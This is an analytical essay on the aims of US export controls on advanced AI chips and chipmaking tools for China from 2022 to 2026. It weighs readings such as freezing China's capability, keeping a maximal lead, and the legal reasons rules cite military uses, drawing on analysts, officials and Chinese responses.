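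Mast mostly talked about winning a race. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes him predicting that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell to it freely. When his House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced another bill, the Chip Security Act, he told members that it made no sense to give China "any capability, inroad, or advantage". This wording fits the aim of a maximal lead, as does a joint statement that he and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) issued in April. They said the controls had strengthened America's advantage, and proposed to secure its lead by "ending Beijing's access to U.S. and allied technology".

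The committee also wanted tighter controls on chipmaking machines. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Mast argued that China could not make its own advanced chips without foreign tools and probably would not be able to for years. If he is right, the case for selling H200s is weaker, because Chinese developers would depend on American chips whether or not Washington allowed the sales, though they would have fewer chips without them.

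Democrats put more weight on military uses and on the administration's motives. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded the H200 licensing records and cited the chips' military potential, according to Meeks's office. At the July 2026 hearing, Meeks accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" with China. He pointed out that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important.

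Some evidence supports the charge. Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that the department had held off listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 others to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Lutnick's remark about magnets also supports it. If the administration was trading chips for concessions, the level of Chinese AI it would accept would depend on what China offered, and neither a fixed ceiling nor a lead would describe the policy well.

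### A new goal or a new method

Officials who have changed only their methods still name the same harm and argue that the new policy will prevent it better. Their goal is more likely to have changed if they stop naming the harm or accept a result that would once have counted as failure.

By that test, dropping the Diffusion Rule was mainly a change of method. Kessler still wanted to keep advanced AI from adversaries, but he thought the rule would alienate friendly countries without helping much.

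The H20 decision is harder to judge. Lutnick's argument about dependence is about method if he believed that sales would eventually leave China further behind, but he did not say how far behind he wanted China to be. When Chinese buyers held back, the administration offered them a much better chip, which would be reasonable whether the purpose was to compete with Huawei or to earn money. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, which suggests that he wanted the sales and did not merely tolerate them.

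The H200 rule looks more like a change of goal. Sullivan had wanted as large a lead as possible, but under the January 2026 rule it was enough for China not to exceed the United States. BIS also stopped explaining why chips above the old limit would be dangerous in civilian hands. It did not argue in the preamble that the rule was a better way to maximize the US lead, though someone could defend it that way. Nor did it claim that the sales would slow Huawei or reduce China's total computing power.

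The November 2026 rule complicates this account. Along with rescinding the Diffusion Rule, BIS restricted data centers that let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Under the new rule, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center needed a license if they knew it would provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is far below what frontier training requires.

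The timing seems odd, because the United States was licensing hundreds of thousands of chips for China while restricting a few hundred in Malaysia. The aim of keeping a bounded lead can explain part of this. A Chinese company that rented Blackwell chips abroad would be using the newest American hardware, and the limit on what it could buy at home would matter much less. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the rule as closing that loophole. But the rule also restricts H200s in foreign data centers, even though BIS was willing to license H200s for use in China itself.

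Morrison Foerster sees the rule as part of a long but uneven trend toward tighter controls since October 2022. Alternatively, different parts of the government may have wanted different things. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. Agencies seldom say that others wrote their rules. The strictest chip control of Trump's second term therefore seems to have come from outside the bureau that was approving the H200 sales.

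## How analysts have read the aims

Analysts have argued about the purpose of the chip controls since before the first rule came out. Some concluded that the US government wanted to freeze China at a fixed technical level, or to cut it off from advanced AI altogether. Others think it wanted the largest possible lead. A third group says it had several aims, or no aim clear enough to measure success against. Many of the most confident readings date from late 2022, before anyone could see what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would do with its limits as chips improved.

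### Freezing China in place

According to Rhodium Group's *Running Target*, a research note published just before the October 2022 rule, the White House wanted to "freeze China's capabilities in place at 14nm". Smaller numbers mean newer generations of chips, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could already make 14-nanometer ones. A 14-nanometer limit was much stricter than existing international controls, which concentrated on chips of about 5 nanometers and below.

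*The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022), published two months after the rule, also used the word "freeze." Kevin Wolf had run export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama. He and Martijn Rasser thought the ban on American help for advanced Chinese chip plants was mainly meant to stop China from making processors of the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer. CNAS's summary of *The Illusion of Controls* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) also referred to a freeze.

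The best evidence that the controls were meant to stop China from advancing is where BIS drew the line and how long it kept it there. Triolo points out in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the leading manufacturers were already making 7- and 5-nanometer chips in 2022, and BIS was still using the 16/14-nanometer definition of "advanced" in 2025. Triolo offers this as a criticism, but officials with that aim would have set the line close to what China could already do and left it there.

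BIS tried to push China's chipmaking back, not just freeze it. Gregory Allen noted in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, written days after the rule, that SMIC had begun mass-producing 14-nanometer chips only that year, eight years after Intel. A freeze would have let the SMIC plant that made these chips keep running, but BIS cut off even older, less advanced equipment for it. Allen concluded that the government was trying to put the production line out of business.

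Allen called the policy "strangling with an intent to kill" because each restriction blocked a way around another. If China could not buy the best AI chips, it might design its own, so BIS restricted design software. China might then make those chips at home, so BIS restricted chipmaking machines, and it restricted parts in case China tried to build the machines. This is good evidence that BIS was trying to close every route to advanced chips, but not that it was attacking Chinese industry in general. Allen did not think it was, and he contrasted the rule with that year's controls on Russia, which were intended to cause a recession.

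A freeze can also be a means to more than one goal. Rhodium's analysts thought officials wanted a fixed line because it would produce the largest possible lead. Allen also expected a fixed line to widen the gap. Neither claimed that Washington had identified a dangerous level of AI and wanted to keep China below it.

### The largest possible lead

People who think the aim was the largest possible lead rely mostly on Jake Sullivan's September 2022 speech. *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a note in the American Journal of International Law, treats the speech as explaining the rule's rationale in advance. Triolo calls the whole approach the "Sullivan Doctrine".

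After President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Sullivan told The New York Times that "we are literally handing away our advantage", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. Someone concerned mainly with a particular dangerous capability would more naturally have complained that China was about to get it. This is only one remark, made in opposition, but it matches what Sullivan said in office.

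Triolo reports Wolf's view that export controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance. In his 2023 *Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, Wolf described the new objectives as "strategic", meaning that they concerned technologies that strengthen China or Russia broadly, not only items with a direct link to weapons. He found those objectives in both Sullivan's speeches and BIS's preambles, and did not treat the two as being in conflict.

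The journal note separates the aims differently. According to the note, the government used the CHIPS Act to keep its technological advantage and the export rule to prevent adversaries from "equaling or gaining that advantage". BIS drew a similar distinction in 2023. But preventing an adversary from drawing level is still a frontier-relative goal, though it requires a smaller lead than Sullivan wanted.

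More recent writers tend to describe the US lead in terms of time. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the policy aims to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time to develop its own. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) observes that the debate has moved from whether the controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

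How much a delay is worth depends on what happens when it ends. Triolo describes, without accepting, the argument that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, the lead has to last only until someone builds superintelligence. Nobody knows how large a lead that would take, which would be a reason to want the largest lead possible. According to the Brookings article, Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote in January 2026 that many decisions about chip controls depend on how close superintelligence is.

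This is the most coherent explanation for seeking the largest possible lead, but it may fit officials' later thinking better than their views in 2022. Sullivan's speech that year also named biotechnology and clean energy as force multipliers, and neither has an obvious end point.

Some apparent support for the maximal-lead reading is advice about what the controls should aim for, rather than a description of their existing aims. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) argues that the central goal should be to maintain American leadership and keep China from closing the gap. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, would have had little need to recommend this if it thought the government was already doing it well. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) likewise urged BIS to act "preemptively" against technologies that look harmless today, which suggests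 its members found the existing policy too narrow.

### Several aims and no agreed measure

Before the first rule, Rhodium's analysts warned that officials might group human rights, supply chains, data privacy and cybersecurity together as national security. Later lists of the aims differ. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* gives three aims for the 2022 rule, all steps toward one result: impairing Chinese AI and supercomputing, stopping China from making its own high-end chips, and stopping it from building chipmaking machines. Triolo's list includes denying China military and surveillance technology, preserving American advantages, and building supply chains around trusted countries. These aims can conflict, since a control that protects an American advantage this year may drive customers away from American suppliers.

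Gina Raimondo said in an interview while she was Commerce Secretary that the chip controls were meant to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models". The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* reports that her statement brought confusion in the industry to a peak. An exporter who had been watching for military customers would now have had to worry about any customer that trained large models.

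Wolf was more satisfied than Rostoum with how officials had explained the controls' aims. In his 2024 *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf recalled asking in 2021 for a coherent statement of the new security objectives and said this "has largely occurred". In *US Chips and China*, Rostoum still treats it as an open question whether Washington wants to slow China, compete alongside it or make itself resilient whatever China does. CFR's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* calls the H200 rule "strategically incoherent". Wolf and Rostoum differ partly because Wolf testified before Trump returned to office, while Rostoum wrote after Beijing began discouraging purchases of some American chips. Wolf was also asking for less than Rostoum. Officials had explained which technologies worried them and why, but had not said what result would be good enough.

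The same facts can support opposite verdicts on the controls. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometer-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at Taiwan's leading chipmaker, TSMC, and yields about a third as many working chips. If the cost estimate is per wafer, each working chip costs SMIC about 4.2 to 4.5 times as much as it costs TSMC.

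| Suppose the aim was to | Then SMIC's 5-nanometer-class chips show |
|---|---|
| Freeze Chinese chipmaking at 14 nanometers | Failure |
| Keep the largest possible lead | Some success, because China pays far more for each chip |
| Deny China a dangerous AI capability | Nothing definite, because nobody has said how many chips that would take |
| Raise China's costs | Success |

The Asia Society article judges the controls by the burdens they impose, and argues that officials intended to create friction by pushing Chinese companies onto inferior hardware. Steinfeld (2025), in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, also credits the controls with imposing burdens, but thinks they may undermine their own objectives. This standard is weak because almost any restriction would meet it. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* instead examines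 whether the controls have constrained China's AI and high-end chips, and finds limited progress.

Wolf told Congress in 2023 that BIS lacked the resources to properly evaluate how effective any of its controls were, and he asked lawmakers to fund an office to do so. Triolo says nobody carried out a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 controls.

The aim may also have changed. Leicht argues in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that the original aim was narrow, and that banning chips used mainly to run finished models broke with it by shifting attention to how widely China could deploy AI. A policy could delay a Chinese frontier model yet fail completely to limit deployment if Chinese companies had enough older chips to serve their customers.

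Triolo wants to return to a sliding scale. He suggests defining the cutting edge as Nvidia's Rubin or Feynman generation and an advanced chip as 3 or 2 nanometers, with regular updates. That would give officials a bounded, measurable lead. It would also let American companies sell much more to China. Triolo advises businesses on China, but his complaint about definitions could still be right.

Most of these writers see vagueness as a drawback. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) lists ambiguity among the problems with the H200 policy. There is also a reasonable case for vagueness. If BIS announced exactly how much Chinese AI it would tolerate, companies could aim just below that level, as Nvidia did with the chip limits. A loosely stated purpose might also be easier for allies with different worries to support. But Wolf warned in 2023 that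 uncertainty about the direction of American controls encourages foreign customers to design American parts out of their products. And the case for secrecy applies mostly to thresholds, so a government could say whether it wanted to cap Chinese AI or keep a lead over it without revealing the exact cap or lead.

### Why the rules dwell on weapons

Officials talked more about keeping a technological lead in speeches than BIS did in the preambles to its rules, and the law may be one reason. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) stresses that Congress allowed controls only as far as necessary for military or foreign policy reasons. The statute also mentions technological leadership, but a rule is easier to defend legally if it is justified by missiles rather than market share.

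Judges require very little justification from an agency that gives a security reason. Cremean's main example is a lawsuit by FedEx, which objected to being held strictly liable for packages containing restricted items. The trial court asked only whether the regulations were rationally related to a legitimate government interest, and held that national security and foreign policy were enough. FedEx lost again on appeal. Steinfeld adds that Congress exempted BIS from most of the procedures other agencies must follow, so opponents have few grounds for a challenge.

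This deference also means that fear of losing in court cannot be the whole reason for the military language. If judges accept almost any security reason, BIS could probably have cited American leadership and still won. Cremean even writes that officials can now impose controls whenever American market leadership is threatened. That seems too strong, given that Congress wrote the leadership paragraph partly to stop controls from hurting American companies.

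The legal pressure was strongest for the control on Americans' work in Chinese chip plants, which BIS had to connect to weapons programs. Rasser and Wolf doubted that allies would interpret their own laws that broadly.

Those allies gave BIS another reason to justify its controls in terms of weapons. Wolf told the commission in 2024 that allied export laws are largely limited to weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms and related goods. He also said no ally would adopt a control just to help American industry. A preamble about staying ahead of China would have done little to help Dutch or Japanese officials justify the same restriction at home.

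Trade law also gives governments a reason to cite security rather than commercial aims. Kho and McNamara's *Focus on China* explains that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may break its rules when they consider it necessary for their "essential security interests". The exception covers nuclear materials, arms and supplies for armed forces, and measures taken during war or another emergency in international relations, but not commercial leadership. *Focus on China*, written before the October 2022 rule, argued that Washington was already using security powers against economic competition.

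The legal incentives gave BIS good reason to use military language whether or not it had a competitive aim, so that language is weaker evidence of its aims than it looks. But none of this establishes that BIS was hiding a competitive aim, because an official who cared only about weapons would have written the same preamble.

### The case for taking the military reasons at face value

Rasser and Wolf did not consider the stated aims a pretext. The United States had for decades banned exports to China of anything designed or modified for military use, so any new control would have to cover commercial products. They thought officials had decided that advanced commercial chips were now critical to designing modern weapons. On that view, the ability to make such chips in China was a risk regardless of who used them.

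The Foreign Service Journal (2025) traces the reasoning behind the controls to the years after the Second World War, when officials also restricted civilian goods that might strengthen an adversary's industry and thereby its armed forces. A Phenomenal World review of *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* argues that export controls have mixed military and economic reasons throughout their history, often in the same decision.

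Allen uses a 2015 case to explain why BIS stopped trying to single out military buyers. That year, the Obama administration blocked Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but the university obtained the chips through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers with them.

A more general argument is that if AI improves logistics, intelligence and weapons design all at once, a lead in AI is a military lead. Sullivan's speech and BIS's preambles would then describe the same worry. The journal note quotes a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that an adversary who surpassed the United States in chips over the long term "could gain the upper hand in every domain of warfare".

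Triolo, writing in early 2026, disputes the military case for the controls. He saw no evidence that any armed forces had gained a decisive new capability from generative AI, and he noted that China's leading developers are private companies with mostly civilian customers. His objection is fair but limited, because controls are supposed to work before a weapon exists. Outsiders have to take much of the military case on trust, since most of its details are classified, according to Rasser and Wolf.

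I put more weight on the supercomputer case than on either side's claims about generative AI, because it involves a known military buyer and a narrower control that failed. The case is evidence that BIS's concern about weapons was sincere.

 It does not settle whether officials wanted a ceiling on Chinese capability or a lead over it.

### Containment or a narrow control

The Chinese government has never accepted the military explanation. According to the journal note, China called the October 2022 controls "sci-tech hegemony" and "technological bullying". In December 2022 it opened a dispute at the WTO, and its commerce ministry accused Washington of having "overstretched the notion of national security". Xi Jinping told President Biden in November 2023 that stifling China's technological progress was "nothing but a move to contain China's high-quality development", according to China's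 Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A year later he told Biden that "small courtyards with high walls" were not what major powers do, as Export Compliance Daily's *Biden, Xi Talk Chip Export Controls in Final Meeting* (2024) reports.

Biden answered in 2023 that the United States would not supply technology that China could use against American forces, according to a US official quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *President Biden*. The next day he told business leaders that his administration was "de-risking and diversifying" its economic relations with China, "not decoupling", according to The Independent. BIS had already denied that the controls were protective trade measures.

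The charge of protectionism is the weaker of China's two complaints. Protection normally helps domestic companies sell more, but American chip designers and equipment makers lost some of their best customers because of these controls. The charge of containment is harder to dismiss, partly because people use the word for different things. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, say that the core logic was containment for years, but they are referring to high-end chips and the equipment to make them, while Xi was talking about China's development as a whole.

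The evidence for the narrower meaning is strong. BIS said in December 2024 that it wanted to slow China's military AI and impair its independent chip industry, and it applied the controls to civilian buyers too. The controls hurt some companies with large consumer businesses. Allen thought the 2022 rule was an attempt to close the most advanced production lines of YMTC, a Chinese memory maker that Apple had been considering as a supplier for iPhones sold in China.

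The Dutch government's first reaction also helps China's case. Rasser and Wolf report that it was willing to stop exports to military users, but apparently thought the threat from ordinary chipmaking tools was too indirect to justify new controls. The Netherlands had no wish to excuse Beijing, but it had sales to protect because its equipment maker ASML earned nearly 15 percent of its revenue in China.

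The evidence that the controls were meant to contain the whole Chinese economy is much weaker. BIS left most older chips alone, and Wolf told Congress that it had not aimed the controls at them. Triolo replies that China plans to spread AI through 90 percent of its economy by 2030, so Chinese leaders can see a limit on AI chips as a limit on growth. That gives them good reason to fear the controls' effect, but it is weaker evidence of what American officials intended.

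China has since given a military justification for its own export controls. It imposed licensing on rare earths and magnets in April 2025. According to Triolo, a senior Chinese trade official said afterward that China could not have its rare earths "coming back to us in missile guidance systems". Triolo thinks China is trying to limit its controls to military users, while the US controls reach far into civilian supply chains. But manufacturers in many civilian industries also depend on those magnets and now need Beijing's permission to buy them.
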